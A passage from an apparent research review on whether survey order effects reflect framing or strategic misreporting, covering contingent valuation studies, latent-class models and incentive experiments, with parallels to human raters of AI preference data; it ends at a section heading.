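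When the interviewer asked about £100 first, the other price made no significant difference to acceptance of £100. Bateman and colleagues take this as further support for asymmetric over symmetric anchoring. Pure anchoring explains it at least as well, since it does not affect first answers. Replacing £150 with £200 raised acceptance of £100 by 13.1 percentage points when £100 came second and by 4.8 when it came first, but with about 100 households in each group, chance could easily produce a difference that large between the two increases.

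### Average values and the preferred model

Bateman and colleagues also used different sets of answers to estimate the average amount households would pay, with £200, the highest price in the survey, as the upper limit.

| Answers used | Average (95% interval) | Probability of so large a difference from first answers by chance |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | £96.98 (£90.72–£101.90) | – |
| Second answers | £86.09 (£79.64–£92.12) | Below 0.001 |
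| All answers | £88.47 (£84.17–£92.74) | 0.002 |
| First answers and ascending second answers | £87.06 (£82.53–£91.58) | Below 0.001 |
| First answers and descending second answers | £96.11 (£90.83–£100.79) | 0.701 |

Adding the second answers from people whose second price was higher cuts the average by about £10, while adding those from people whose second price was lower hardly changes it. Bateman and colleagues read this as a sign of asymmetric anchoring and therefore of strategy. It looks more like DeShazo's framing model, in which only a higher second price gets a biased answer. The averages are an insensitive test, though, because combining second answers with all the first answers dilutes any effect.

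The researchers then fitted statistical models to all the prices at once, allowing for income, age, sex and how often people visited the rivers and lakes. A model with the same distribution of values in all four positions fitted badly. In their preferred model, first answers depended on the price but not on whether it was the lower or the higher of the pair. Second answers followed the pattern of pure anchoring. When the lower price came second, they implied values about a third higher than first answers did. When the higher price came second, the implied values were a little over a third lower if the two prices were £50 apart, and the drop grew with the gap.

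The preferred model assumes that first answers are equal. A test against a model with no such restrictions did not reject it (p = 0.11), but this does not show that first answers are equal. The £100 answers on their own suggest that they did differ. The paper's three analyses each favour a different row of the prediction table, and Bateman and colleagues settle on asymmetric anchoring mainly because they consider the direct comparisons of acceptance rates the most informative.

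### Strategy or a weighted anchor

Even if asymmetric anchoring is the right description, it need not be strategic. Bateman and colleagues class symmetric anchoring as psychological and say pure anchoring has no strategic equivalent. Pure anchoring gives the first price all the weight, symmetric anchoring gives it half, and asymmetric anchoring gives it something in between. If a mental shortcut can give the first price 50% or 100% of the weight, there is no obvious reason why it couldn't give it 70%.

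Suppose the anchor is 70% of the first price plus 30% of the second, and people move 30% of the way from their initial value towards it. Someone with initial value v and anchor a then accepts £100 if

v + 0.3(a − v) ≥ 100, or v ≥ (100 − 0.3a) / 0.7

When the pair is £100 and £200 and the interviewer starts with £200, the anchor is £170, and anyone with an initial value of at least £70 will accept £100. The next table gives the same calculation for the other positions, along with the shares of respondents in Norwich who accepted £100.

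| Position of £100 | Other price | Anchor | Lowest initial value that leads to a yes | Accepted in Norwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower price, asked second | £200 | £170 | £70 | 61.5% |
| Lower price, asked first | £200 | £130 | £87 | 46.9% |
| Higher price, asked first | £50 | £85 | £106 | 36.6% |
| Higher price, asked second | £50 | £65 | £115 | 23.7% |

Nobody in the example misreports anything. The weights are illustrative, but any weight between a half and one on the first price gives the same order.

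The strategic account also struggles to explain why more people accepted £100 after hearing £200. For a respondent who values the clean-up at £90, accepting £100 is a bad deal whether that price comes first or second. A respondent who values it at £130 would accept £100 if that were the real cost. But if they hear £200 first and take the first price as the likelier cost, they may suspect that the bill will end up near £200 and refuse £100. The belief that Bateman and colleagues attribute to strategic respondents should therefore make people less likely to accept £100 after hearing £200, but acceptance was 14.6 points higher than when the interviewer asked about £100 first.

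The order could still carry information if people took a high first price as a sign of a thorough clean-up and came to value the clean-up more. They would then be honestly reporting a revised preference. Their answers could also be strategic. People who hear £100 first may refuse it for fear of encouraging the water company to charge £200, while those who have already refused £200 can safely accept £100. In a note, Bateman and colleagues similarly suspect that high prices may look like an attempt by the authority to extract as much as households will pay. But they report no data on what respondents believed about the cost or the authority, so this remains a guess.

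If the interviewer had tossed a coin in front of the respondent to decide which price to ask about first, the order could not have been a clue to the true cost.

The abstract of the 2006 paper says that the format induces strategic behaviour. The abstract of the journal version, *Procedural Invariance Testing of the One-and-One-Half-Bound Dichotomous Choice Elicitation Method* (Bateman, Day and colleagues, 2009), is more cautious. It still reports that responses failed crucial tests of procedural invariance. On the cause, it mentions only tests of competing models, including strategic misreporting of standard preferences and nonstandard accounts of how people form preferences, and doesn't say which model the results support. The failure of invariance is therefore the finding to rely on.

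### Showing all the questions in advance

If people misreport because they discover strategic opportunities as they go along, showing them every question at the start should change their answers. Day, Bateman and colleagues (2012) tried this in *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies*, using a large survey about improving tap water. The survey was a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, including price. Some respondents saw all the choices before they began, and others saw them one at a time. The researchers also systematically varied the order of the choices.

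They distinguished position effects, which depend on how many questions came before, regardless of their content, from precedent effects, which depend on what the earlier questions offered, such as a lower price for the same water. Scheufele and Bennett, summarising the results in *Effects of alternative elicitation formats in discrete choice experiments*, report that precedent effects occurred with and without advance disclosure, while position effects occurred mainly when people saw the questions one at a time.

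The reduction in position effects is compatible with strategic answering. A respondent who has seen the whole list knows the lowest price for each improvement and can reject higher prices from the first question. But a sincere respondent may need a few questions to get used to the task, and reading the list beforehand could provide the same practice. Fatigue is a less likely explanation, since people should tire whether or not they have seen the questions in advance.

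Precedent effects are harder to attribute to strategy if they persist when respondents are told all the prices in advance. Someone who already knows that an improvement is available for £20 learns nothing when that offer comes up just before one for £40, so if they are planning ahead, the order shouldn't matter. The last offer they saw could still act as an anchor or make the next one feel like a bad deal. This reasoning applies in Norwich, where everyone was told both prices and the order still mattered. Strategy can't be ruled out there, because respondents may have skimmed the list, forgotten it, or taken the order as a clue to which offer was genuine.

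Disclosing the prices in advance also helps strategic respondents plan their answers and gives suggestible ones more numbers to anchor on, so these effects are hard to separate. A developer who let half the raters read a whole batch of replies before judging any of them would face the same difficulty. A difference between the halves would show that reading ahead had affected the judgments, but not whether raters had answered strategically or been swayed by the other replies.

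In an earlier working paper, *Choice set awareness and ordering effects in discrete choice experiments* (2008), Bateman, Carson and the same six colleagues listed strategic behaviour and mental shortcuts as possible causes of ordering effects. Scheufele and Bennett (2010), in *Ordering effects and strategic response in discrete choice experiments*, explain the kinds of response that the working paper considered. A strict cost minimiser assumes that the authority can provide the improvement at the lowest price seen so far, and never accepts a higher price for a similar level of provision. A weaker cost minimiser might accept £40 after seeing £20, in case the improvement is never provided at the lower price. Other respondents judge each offer as a good or bad deal compared with earlier ones. These deal judgers can make exactly the same choices as weaker cost minimisers, even though their preferences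 are not stable and those of the cost minimisers are.

Scheufele and Bennett looked for these patterns in a survey of Sydney residents about preserving a wilderness area. They sorted each question by whether its price was the highest or the lowest the respondent had seen so far. Respondents did not behave like strict cost minimisers, but the results fitted either of the other two descriptions. In the journal version, *Response Strategies and Learning in Discrete Choice Experiments*, they suggest that people may have reacted only when a price was high compared with earlier ones. This counts somewhat against anchoring, which should work in both directions, but a strategic respondent and one who follows DeShazo's framing model would both react this way. Day and Pinto Prades (2010), in *Ordering anomalies in choice experiments*, found order effects similar to those in yes-or-no price surveys,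 though by Scheufele and Bennett's account the study gave little support to a strategic explanation.

The Sydney surveys also included a group that answered only one question, which the Norwich study lacked. About 1,440 people made a single choice between doing nothing and preserving land at a stated cost, while four other groups, each of about 370 people, made four such choices. In *Effects of alternative elicitation formats*, Scheufele and Bennett estimate that people who answered one question would pay $6.44 for each extra percentage point of land preserved, compared with $2.41 to $2.99 in the groups that answered four.

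The first answers from people who made four choices gave an estimate of $6.20, close to the single-question result. These people knew they would get four questions but not what the prices would be, so expecting more questions did not by itself change the first answer. The fall came from the later answers. Most of the change was in how strongly people responded to cost, which Scheufele and Bennett consider more consistent with strategy than with people discovering what they wanted. They add that people judging offers against earlier ones, or growing more doubtful about the true cost, could have had the same effect. Only about four in ten respondents agreed that their choices would affect how the land was managed, so many may have seen little to gain from answering strategically.

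In *Examining ordering effects and strategic behaviour in a discrete choice experiment*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2021) used people's beliefs about a survey to look for a strategic motive. They asked people about improvements to cyclone warnings and divided them into possibly strategic and non-strategic groups, according to whether they thought the survey had consequences and that they would have to pay. The possibly strategic group's preferences were less stable over the six choices, and its answers diverged from the other group's from the fourth choice onwards. This links an order effect to beliefs that strategic misreporting requires. But the researchers did not assign those beliefs at random, and people who take a survey's consequences seriously may also look more closely at the prices, or learn more from them as they go.

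## Statistical models that sort respondents by how they answer

Researchers who compare groups, as in the Norwich survey, look for the one explanation that best fits everybody's answers. But if some respondents are strategic while others anchor, the averages may fit neither explanation well. A latent-class model allows for such a mixture by assuming that each respondent belongs to one of several types, each with its own rule for answering. The types are called latent because nobody can observe them directly, but an analyst can estimate how common each one is from the pattern of answers.

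Suppose everyone answers two price questions, and a model uses the answers to estimate the probability that each person is truthful or strategic. Truthful respondents say yes to both questions 50% of the time, and strategic respondents do so 20% of the time. If 60% of the sample is truthful, the share of people who say yes twice is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 38%. Someone who said yes twice is then truthful with probability 0.30 / 0.38, or 79%.

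In practice the analyst sees only the 38% and has to infer the 60% from it. That estimate depends heavily on the assumed rules. If strategic respondents say yes twice 35% of the time, the same 38% means that only 20% of the sample is truthful.

With more questions and more types, the probability of one respondent's whole set of answers is

L = Σ_q H_q × Π_t P(answer t | type q)

where H_q is the share of type q, and the product runs over the questions t. The analyst chooses the shares and the preference parameters that make everyone's answers, taken together, as probable as possible.

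### Paying to bury power lines

*Modelling heterogeneity in response behaviour towards a sequence of discrete choice questions* (McNair, Hensher and Bennett, 2011) applied this method to the dispute over order effects. It used a 2009 online survey that asked homeowners in the Australian Capital Territory whether they would make a single payment of between A$1,000 and A$16,000 to have the overhead electricity and telecommunications wires in their suburb replaced with underground ones.

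Each respondent made four choices. One group of 292 people chose each time between the existing wires and one underground option, and another group of 290 had two underground options to consider. The options also differed in the number and length of power cuts, but only within a narrow range, so respondents saw similar options at very different prices. McNair and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made opportunities to answer strategically obvious and strengthened the influence of the prices. The software rotated the order of the questions and did not let people go back.

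The model has three types of respondent. Let V(c) be a respondent's net benefit from replacing overhead wires with underground ones at price c. It also depends on the power cuts and the respondent's age and income.

| Type | Utility of keeping the wires | Utility of burying them at price c |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0 | V(c) |
| Value-learning | 0 | V(c) + γ(m − M) |
| Strategic | (a/h) × V(a) | p × V(c), where p is the larger of a/h and c/h |

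Here m is the average and h the highest of the prices the respondent has seen so far, including the current one. M is the average price in the whole survey, and a is the highest price the respondent has already accepted. The larger the gap between the two options' utilities, the more likely the respondent is to choose the better one, according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

Truthful respondents consider only the question in front of them. Value-learners are unsure what underground wires are worth to them and take high prices as a sign of high value, so this type covers anchoring. Strategic respondents treat an offer they have already accepted as a fallback, so when they choose the overhead wires in a later question, they are holding out for the earlier offer. But they also worry that the project will not go ahead if households seem unwilling to pay much. The model assumes they estimate the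 chance that it will go ahead as the highest price they have accepted divided by the highest price they have seen.

Suppose a strategic respondent accepts a price of $4,000 and is then offered $8,000. The respondent believes the project has a 50% chance of going ahead if they refuse and a 100% chance if they accept. If they value underground wires at $10,000, refusing gives an expected benefit of 0.5 × (10,000 − 4,000) = $3,000, and accepting gives 10,000 − 8,000 = $2,000. The strategic respondent therefore refuses, though a truthful one would accept, and would agree to $8,000 only if the wires were worth more than $12,000. (The fitted model uses the logarithm of the price, which raises this threshold to $16,000.) If the second offer is $2,000 instead, the respondent believes the project is certain to go ahead whatever they answer, so they take the cheaper offer.

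### Prices seen and prices accepted

Value-learners react to the prices they have seen, while strategic respondents react mainly to the prices they have accepted. The two types can produce the same order effect, so the model has to use this difference to tell them apart.

Some respondents value underground wires at $5,000 and are offered them for $4,000 in the second question. If the first price was $2,000, a learner is less willing to pay because the earlier price was low. A strategic respondent, who has already accepted the $2,000 offer, refuses the $4,000 one because a 50% chance of gaining $3,000 is better than a certain gain of $1,000. If the first price was $6,000, the learner is more willing to pay. The strategic respondent refused that price, so they have no earlier deal to fall back on and accept the $4,000 offer. Both types are therefore more likely to accept $4,000 after a first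 price of $6,000 than after one of $2,000.

Strategic respondents and learners can differ when they would honestly refuse $4,000. Suppose a respondent values the wires at $3,500 and has already turned down $6,000. A strategic respondent has no reason to accept $4,000, but a learner may well accept it because the two prices average $5,000. The Norwich respondents who accepted £100 more often after hearing £200 behaved like learners in this respect.

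The distinction is less reliable for another kind of framing effect. McNair and colleagues note that DeShazo's framing model shares the main predictions of their strategic rule, so a respondent who fits DeShazo's model would look strategic without misreporting anything. The strategic share is therefore better read as the share of people whose answers depended on what they had already accepted, for whatever reason.

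### The estimated shares

| Type | One underground option (rough 95% interval) | Two underground options (rough 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 27% (4–50%) | 13% (0–78%) |
| Value-learning | 41% (23–59%) | 42% (3–81%) |
| Strategic | 32% (10–54%) | 45% (7–83%) |

The intervals, calculated from the paper's t-statistics, are wide because each format had only about 200 respondents. The truthful share in the format with two underground options was not statistically different from zero. The shares did not differ significantly between formats, so the rise in the strategic share from 32% to 45% is only weak evidence that a third option encourages strategic answers. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does give some reason to expect that effect.

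The mixture fitted the answers better than a standard model in which everyone is truthful, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. McNair and colleagues also checked whether the types reflected the order of the questions. They scrambled the order of each person's answers in the data, recalculated the price histories and fitted the model again. The effect of the prices people had seen was no longer significant, and neither were the shares of learners and strategic respondents.

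The check against scrambled data is the best evidence in the study. If the types were only differences in taste, the model should have found the same types in the scrambled data, because scrambling leaves tastes unchanged. But the check cannot show that the model divided the order effect correctly between learning and strategy, because scrambling removes both patterns.

Sorting people into types made little difference to the estimated average value of underground wires. Allowing for strategic respondents pushes the estimate up, because they understate what they would pay. Allowing for learners had little effect, because the average price in the survey, about $6,300, happened to be close to the average value. With a different range of prices, allowing for learners could have changed the estimate a lot.

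### How far the shares depend on assumptions

McNair and colleagues wrote the three rules themselves and don't claim they are definitive. The assumed belief about whether the project would go ahead is especially important, because the model doesn't measure what respondents believed. When the researchers included too many similar strategies, the model gave some of them a share of zero. The researchers doubted that such results were stable, so they kept to three broad types. The model still has to divide a respondent who follows some other rule among these three.

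Learners who react more to low prices than to high ones are one such case. An earlier analysis of the same survey, by the same three researchers, found answers that could have come from either such learners or cautious strategic respondents. The latent-class model uses a symmetric learning rule, so it may classify some of these learners as strategic.

The shares also moved when the researchers changed what V(c) included. McNair, Hensher and Bennett (2010), an earlier version with the same main title, left age and income out of the model. It put the strategic shares at 39% and 50%, compared with 32% and 45% in the later version. These differences are well within the margin of error, but both sets of estimates came from the same answers.

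The model lets tastes vary only with age and income. This is meant to make the types differ only in how people answer, but the types can end up reflecting differences in taste too. A price that someone has accepted is both evidence of their tastes and a fallback for them, and a model that leaves out other taste differences may attribute both to strategy.

*It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* (Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues, 2013) shows how serious such confusion can be. It examines latent-class models in which one type of respondent ignores some feature of the options altogether. In a survey of 368 British rail and bus commuters, the usual model estimated that 44% ignored the fare. When the model also let the importance of the fare vary from person to person, that share fell to zero. Many of the people first classified as ignoring the fare apparently just cared about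 it less. In a second survey, of 996 rail commuters, the same change reduced the share from 39% to 16%.

David Hensher, who co-wrote the power-line study, later reported a more mixed result. In *Accounting for Attribute Non-Attendance and Common-Metric Aggregation* (Hensher, Collins and Greene, 2013), letting tastes vary within each type hardly improved the fit for a survey of Australian car travellers, but it raised the share of people who appeared to consider every feature. The scrambling check protects the power-line study from part of this problem, but taste differences could still have distorted the split between learners and strategic respondents.

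The shares also leave out respondents who chose the overhead wires every time, who made up 30% of the sample in the format with one underground option and 24% in the other format. McNair and colleagues dropped them because someone who places a low enough value on underground wires will refuse every offer under any of the three rules. In the format with one underground option, counting them all as truthful would lower the strategic share from 32% to 22% and raise the truthful share from 27% to 49%. Counting them all as strategic would raise the strategic share to 52%. Some may have refused every offer in the hope that the power company would pay, a strategy that the model doesn't include.

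Uniform answers are a common problem in this kind of work. In *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025) combined latent classes with consistency checks in a health survey. They noted that there is no standard for how many failed checks make a respondent's data unacceptable.

### Strategic learning over a sequence

Strategic respondents in the power-line model follow the same rule throughout the survey. But people might instead discover during a survey that they can gain by holding out, which Scheufele and Bennett call strategic learning. These respondents get better at exploiting the questions while their preferences stay the same, unlike in value learning, where preferences change.

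Scheufele and Bennett looked for strategic learning among the roughly 1,480 people who each made four choices in their Sydney wilderness survey. Each set of questions appeared equally often in every position, so changes in people's answers along the sequence could not come from differences in the options offered.

| Position of the question | Chose to pay for preservation | Estimated value of an extra percentage point of land |
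|---|---|---|
| First | 53% | $6.20 |
| Second | 46% | $1.87 |
| Third | 42% | $2.75 |
| Fourth | 44% | $2.28 |

The drop in acceptance was clearest at the two highest prices, $200 and $300. Scheufele and Bennett interpret the drop as a sign that respondents may have learned to exploit the sequence, but concede that their tests cannot distinguish this from value learning.

Almost all the change came between the first and second questions, and the later estimates did not differ significantly from one another, which does not suggest gradual learning of either kind. A respondent who was strategic from the start would produce the same drop, because the first question has no earlier offer to hold out for. Practice with the task may also have contributed, since answers appeared less random after the first question.

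A latent-class model could test for strategic learning by letting the share of strategic respondents, or the weight of the fallback, grow with each question. Four questions provide little data for this test. AI raters often judge far more items in a session, which would make gradual changes easier to see but would also give them more time to tire.

### What a model of AI raters would need

Models with hidden types are common in research on AI preference data, but the types usually differ in what they prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes training methods that alternate between estimating each rater's type and fitting a separate model for each type. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the hidden state is psychological strain, which may shift a rater's judgments without any intention to mislead. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference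 Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, criticise common methods of weighting workers by quality for ignoring strategic behaviour. They assume that workers are strategic and design a rule to keep them honest, so they do not need to estimate how many would misreport. No model published in 2025 or 2026 appears to estimate the share of strategic raters in an AI preference dataset.

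One obstacle is that developers often pool answers without recording who gave them. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two replies reveal only the overall balance of opinion. An even split could mean that raters form two camps with firm views, that they all choose at random, or that none has a preference but the interface forces them to pick.

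Asking the same rater twice can distinguish raters split evenly into two firm camps from raters who choose at random. In both cases, two different raters disagree half the time, but raters with firm preferences never contradict their own earlier answers, while raters who choose at random do so half the time. An option to abstain shows how many raters have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting such answers on a small part of the dataset to keep costs down. Their proof assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, so it fails if raters remember what they chose.

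Other theoretical work reaches similar conclusions about anonymous data. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), pairs of answers from the same person are enough to estimate how much raters vary. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that recovering the full distribution of preferences requires rankings of at least three replies. Neither kind of data identifies strategic misreporting, because consistent misreporting still looks like a firm opinion.

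To add a strategic type, a developer would need to record the order in which each rater saw the items, which reply appeared on which side, and any scores or labels on the screen. The order should also be random. If a platform sends harder items to raters who have done well, a change in their answers may come from the harder items rather than from what they saw earlier.

The log would also have to include each rater's earlier answers, and the developer would have to find an equivalent of the accepted price. In a task that displays other raters' average score, the averages a rater has seen so far can replace the prices seen. The strategic rule would depend instead on the gap between the current average and the rater's own view. The developer would have to estimate that view from items the rater scored before seeing any average.

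Finally, the model would need data on what raters believe about how their answers will be used. McNair and colleagues point out that asking raters whether they answered strategically would be pointless, because strategic respondents would say they had been truthful. Asking whether they think their ratings will change the system is less accusatory, but raters may distort that answer too, and asking before they rate may suggest to them that their ratings will change it.

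In the power-line model, respondent type showed no link to any of the demographic characteristics tested. A more telling test would be whether type is linked to raters' beliefs about whether their answers count. Raters who think their answers count should be more likely to belong to the strategic type, and if they are not, the "strategic" label is probably wrong.

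## Experiments that change what an answer decides

Because researchers can't observe a respondent's motives, they change what the respondent has to gain. They ask everyone the same question and vary whether the answer counts, how it is combined with other answers, or what the respondent might lose by giving it. As in the comparison between a mean and a median, a shift in the answers then points to incentives, because a pure framing effect should stay the same if the question does.

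This reasoning can fail in several ways. Respondents may misunderstand the new rule or not believe it. The sentence announcing the rule adds new wording, which may act as a frame. Higher stakes may make people think harder, which changes their answers without any misreporting. If the answers don't change, respondents may have had no strategic motive, or they may have ignored the announcement.

### Values assigned by the experimenter

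In an ordinary survey, researchers can't compare an answer with the respondent's true preference because they don't know it. Induced-value experiments avoid this problem by assigning each participant a preference. For example, the experimenter promises to pay a participant $7 for her token if the group votes to buy tokens at $5 each. She would gain $2 from the purchase, so her honest vote is yes. Christian Vossler and Michael McKee applied this method to the question formats used in contingent valuation in *Induced-Value Tests of Contingent Valuation Elicitation Mechanisms* (2006).

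Assigned values also help to separate lies from mistakes. Suppose five participants each state a value, and the group buys if the mean is at least $5. Four of them state values that add up to $16, and the fifth has an assigned value of $7. If she reports it honestly, the mean is $4.60 and the group doesn't buy. If she says $9, the mean reaches $5 and she earns $2. Under a majority rule, each stated value of $5 or more counts as one yes vote, so saying $9 has the same effect as saying $7. If she says $9 only under the mean rule, she is probably misreporting strategically. If she says $4 under both rules, she is hurting her own chances and has more likely made a mistake.

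In induced-value experiments, participants read their values off a card, so they don't have to construct a preference. Wording can still confuse or distract them, but it can't shape what they want. These experiments can therefore show how people respond to a rule, but not how often framing shapes real preferences.

### Mistakes that look like framing effects

Even when answering truthfully is in people's interest, they may not see why. A standard example is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, which economists use to find the lowest price a seller would accept. The seller names a price, and the experimenter draws one at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as the seller's, the seller gets the drawn price. Otherwise, the seller keeps the item. The named price affects whether the item sells but not how much the seller gets for it, so the seller does best to name the lowest price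 they would really accept.

In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition* (2014), Timothy Cason and Charles Plott tested the procedure with a card that participants could always exchange for $2. The card was therefore worth $2 to everyone, but most participants named a different price. Many seemed to think they would receive the price they named, as in an ordinary sale.

This mistake can look just like anchoring. Suppose the experimenter draws prices evenly between zero and a maximum M, and a seller wrongly expects to receive the named price x. The seller then tries to maximise

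x × (M − x)/M + 2 × x/M

The first term is the named price times the chance of a sale, and the second is the $2 value of the card times the chance of keeping it. The best price is x = (M + 2)/2, so the seller names $4 when the maximum is $6 and $5 when it is $8. The card's true value is $2 in both cases, but the named price rises with the maximum on the instruction sheet.

The seller shaded the price on purpose, but misunderstood the rule and gained nothing by it. An analyst could easily conclude instead that the higher maximum had anchored the seller. The seller needs practice or a clearer explanation of who pays what, because neither a better rule nor more neutral wording would fix the mistake. Cason and Plott concluded that mistakes of this kind can look like evidence of unusual preferences.

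Explaining the payment rule can also make reports less truthful. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) studied the binarized scoring rule, which asks people how likely an event is and sets their chance of winning a prize by the accuracy of their report. A truthful report gives the best overall chance of winning. Participants who received detailed information about the incentives reported less truthfully than those who did not, and their false reports tended towards the middle of the scale.

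A calculation suggests why. In a common version of the rule, someone who reports a probability q wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not. Suppose the true probability is 20%.

| Report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance of winning if it does not | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 96% | 84% |
| 40% | 64% | 84% | 80% |

Raising a report from 20% to 40% adds 28 percentage points in one case and subtracts 12 in the other. This looks worthwhile to anyone who forgets that the second case is four times as likely. People who are told only that honest reporting is in their interest don't see this tempting comparison. The same risk applies to choice-matching and other payment rules whose logic is hard to check.

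### Votes with a known chance of counting

According to Carson and Groves's theory, if a question is incentive-compatible, the chance that an answer will count should not affect what people say, as long as it is above zero. Carson, Groves and colleagues tested this at a sports-card show in Tucson, Arizona (*Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, 2004). They asked 406 visitors, in groups, to vote on whether everyone in the room should pay $10 for a ticket stub from the 1996 baseball game at which Cal Ripken Jr. set a new record for consecutive games played. If more than half voted yes, everyone would pay and receive a stub.

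In some groups, a roll of a ten-sided die decided whether a successful vote would be binding. In two of these groups, if the vote passed but the die made it non-binding, everyone would get the stub free. This gave people who didn't want to pay $10 a reason to vote yes.

| Chance that a successful vote binds | What happens if it does not bind | Voters | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 96 | 45.8% |
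| 80% | Nobody gets a stub | 46 | 41.3% |
| 50% | Nobody gets a stub | 52 | 48.1% |
| 20% | Nobody gets a stub | 50 | 44.0% |
| 0% | Nobody gets a stub | 58 | 60.3% |
| 80% | Everyone gets a free stub | 55 | 58.2% |
| 20% | Everyone gets a free stub | 49 | 71.4% |

The first four rows fit the theory, with no sign that people voted differently when their vote was less likely to count (p = 0.92). But the groups were small, so the true difference between the 20% and 100% groups could be as large as about 15 percentage points in either direction.

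When the vote could not count, support was 60.3%, significantly higher than in the groups where it might count (p = 0.04). The extra yes votes can't have come from a desire to influence the outcome. Carson and colleagues also found more random variation in these votes, which suggests that people took less care. However, the researchers also changed the wording to stress that the vote was hypothetical, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lower stakes from the effect of the new frame.

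The last two rows show that people respond to a reason to vote yes. Carson and colleagues describe these votes as misrepresentation, and the votes do mislead anyone who reads them as support for paying $10. But the participants knew they might get the stub free. If the vote succeeded, a 20% chance of having to pay made the average price $2, and an 80% chance made it $8. Someone who values the stub at $5 and doesn't mind the gamble should accept the first offer and refuse the second. Support was 71% at an average price of $2, 58% at $8 and 46% at $10, which looks like ordinary demand. Each voter may have answered honestly about the whole deal, including the chance of a free stub.

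The show had seven time slots for seven versions of the vote, so the differences may partly reflect who came at what hour. Some people also couldn't attend their assigned session. Adjusting for income, age and trading experience did not materially change the results.

### Belief that an answer will influence policy

Real surveys seldom state the chance that an answer will count, so respondents have to guess. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, measured these guesses in an experiment on tree planting in Quebec. Each of 220 participants voted on twelve projects to plant rows of trees on farmland, at a personal cost of C$10 to C$75. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups, which differed in what the votes would decide:

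- In the first group, a die selected one of the twelve projects, which then went ahead with a probability equal to its share of yes votes.
- In the second, every vote put a chip in a bag, and a single draw decided which project, if any, went ahead.
- In the third, participants knew that their votes would help to select a project, but not how.
- In the fourth, the votes could not trigger any project or payment, but the researchers promised to share the results with a government agency, as they did in every group.

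The first three groups paid real money if a project went ahead, and their votes led to three actual plantings. Estimated values did not differ significantly between these groups. For a medium-sized project, the estimate was C$45.05 in the first group and C$59.63 in the fourth, about a third higher (p = 0.01).

After the vote, participants rated how strongly they thought public authorities would take their choices into account, on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "very strongly". In the fourth group, 25 of the 55 answered "weakly" or lower. When Vossler and colleagues left these people out, the estimates for the rest of the group no longer differed significantly from those of the groups that paid.

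That comparison rests on only 30 people, so a difference that is not statistically significant may still be large. In the fitted model, each step up the belief scale lowers the value of the medium-sized project by about C$8, but someone who answered "moderately" would still value it at roughly C$56, well above C$45. The gap shrinks as belief increases, but the data don't show that it disappears.

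The direction of this trend helps to identify the cause. Nobody had told the fourth group how the government would collect the money, so some may have voted yes to get trees at other people's expense. If so, those who most expected the authorities to listen should have overstated the most, but they gave lower values. The excess looks more like careless generosity from people who thought their votes would have no effect. However, the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, and people who trust the authorities may differ in other ways.

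Vossler and colleagues also asked participants whether they had considered how others might vote, which the researchers took as a sign of strategy. One person in the fourth group said yes, compared with 13 of the 52 who had to guess how their votes would select a project. Excluding those who said yes did not change the main results. The researchers acknowledge that people could also say yes out of concern for others. A strategic voter could also deny having considered others' votes.

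Beliefs about consequences may account for part of an effect that researchers often attribute to framing. People usually demand far more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. In *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept*, Vossler, Bergeron and colleagues (2020) studied this gap for wetland conservation in northern Quebec. They found that the two amounts were close to equal among respondents who thought the survey was at least moderately consequential. They suggest that earlier studies may have found large gaps partly because their questions were not incentive-compatible.

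### Wording meant to make truth the best answer

A developer might hope to prevent misreporting by telling raters that exaggeration won't help them. Schläpfer and Bräuer (2007), in *Theoretical incentive properties of contingent valuation questions*, tried this in surveys about reintroducing otters to the Harz region of Germany and the canton of Zurich in Switzerland. They surveyed visitors at outdoor recreation sites, because nature lovers have a motive to exaggerate what they would pay, and collected 772 usable responses. Wording that encouraged honesty should therefore lower the average amount these visitors said they would pay.

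The survey asked respondents for the largest increase in personal taxes they would vote for. The text before the question varied in three ways, which produced eight versions. Half of the versions said the results would show whether people's combined willingness to pay exceeded the cost, which gives respondents a reason to exaggerate. The other half said that only majority support mattered, that everyone had one vote, and that overstating an amount would not bring extra influence. The researchers also varied how uncertain the cost sounded and whether the text mentioned that the survey could influence policy.

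In Zurich, the version with all three truth-promoting features produced the highest average of the eight versions, 146 francs, although it should have produced the lowest. The average was 63 francs when only the decision rule was different. The corresponding averages in the Harz were €36 and €19. A few very large answers affected these figures, and the statistical models showed no consistent effect of any of the changes.

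The wording also did not change the beliefs the researchers measured. Between 49% and 59% of respondents at each site agreed that the survey could affect public policy, and the sentence saying so made no clear difference. The sentence about uncertain costs did not make people less sure that the project would be affordable.

Schläpfer and Bräuer did not ask whether people believed the majority rule, and they doubted that everyone had understood it. The rule was awkward because respondents were told that each person had one vote but were then asked for an amount of money, which would become a yes or a no only when compared with a cost that nobody yet knew. The result is therefore not evidence that respondents were honest all along, since they may have exaggerated under both rules because they had not understood the difference. Similarly, in a laboratory experiment by Burton and colleagues (2003)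 that used assigned values, uncertainty about the cost did not change votes as expected.

Other surveys have had more success in changing beliefs. In *Incentive compatibility and respondent beliefs*, Rondeau and Vossler (2024) conclude from their review that the information in a survey can significantly affect whether respondents think the survey has consequences. An AI developer who tells half the raters that their answers will train a model should therefore check that the message changed what they believed. Without that check, the developer may learn little about incentives from comparing the two halves.

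### Training an AI through a bargaining game

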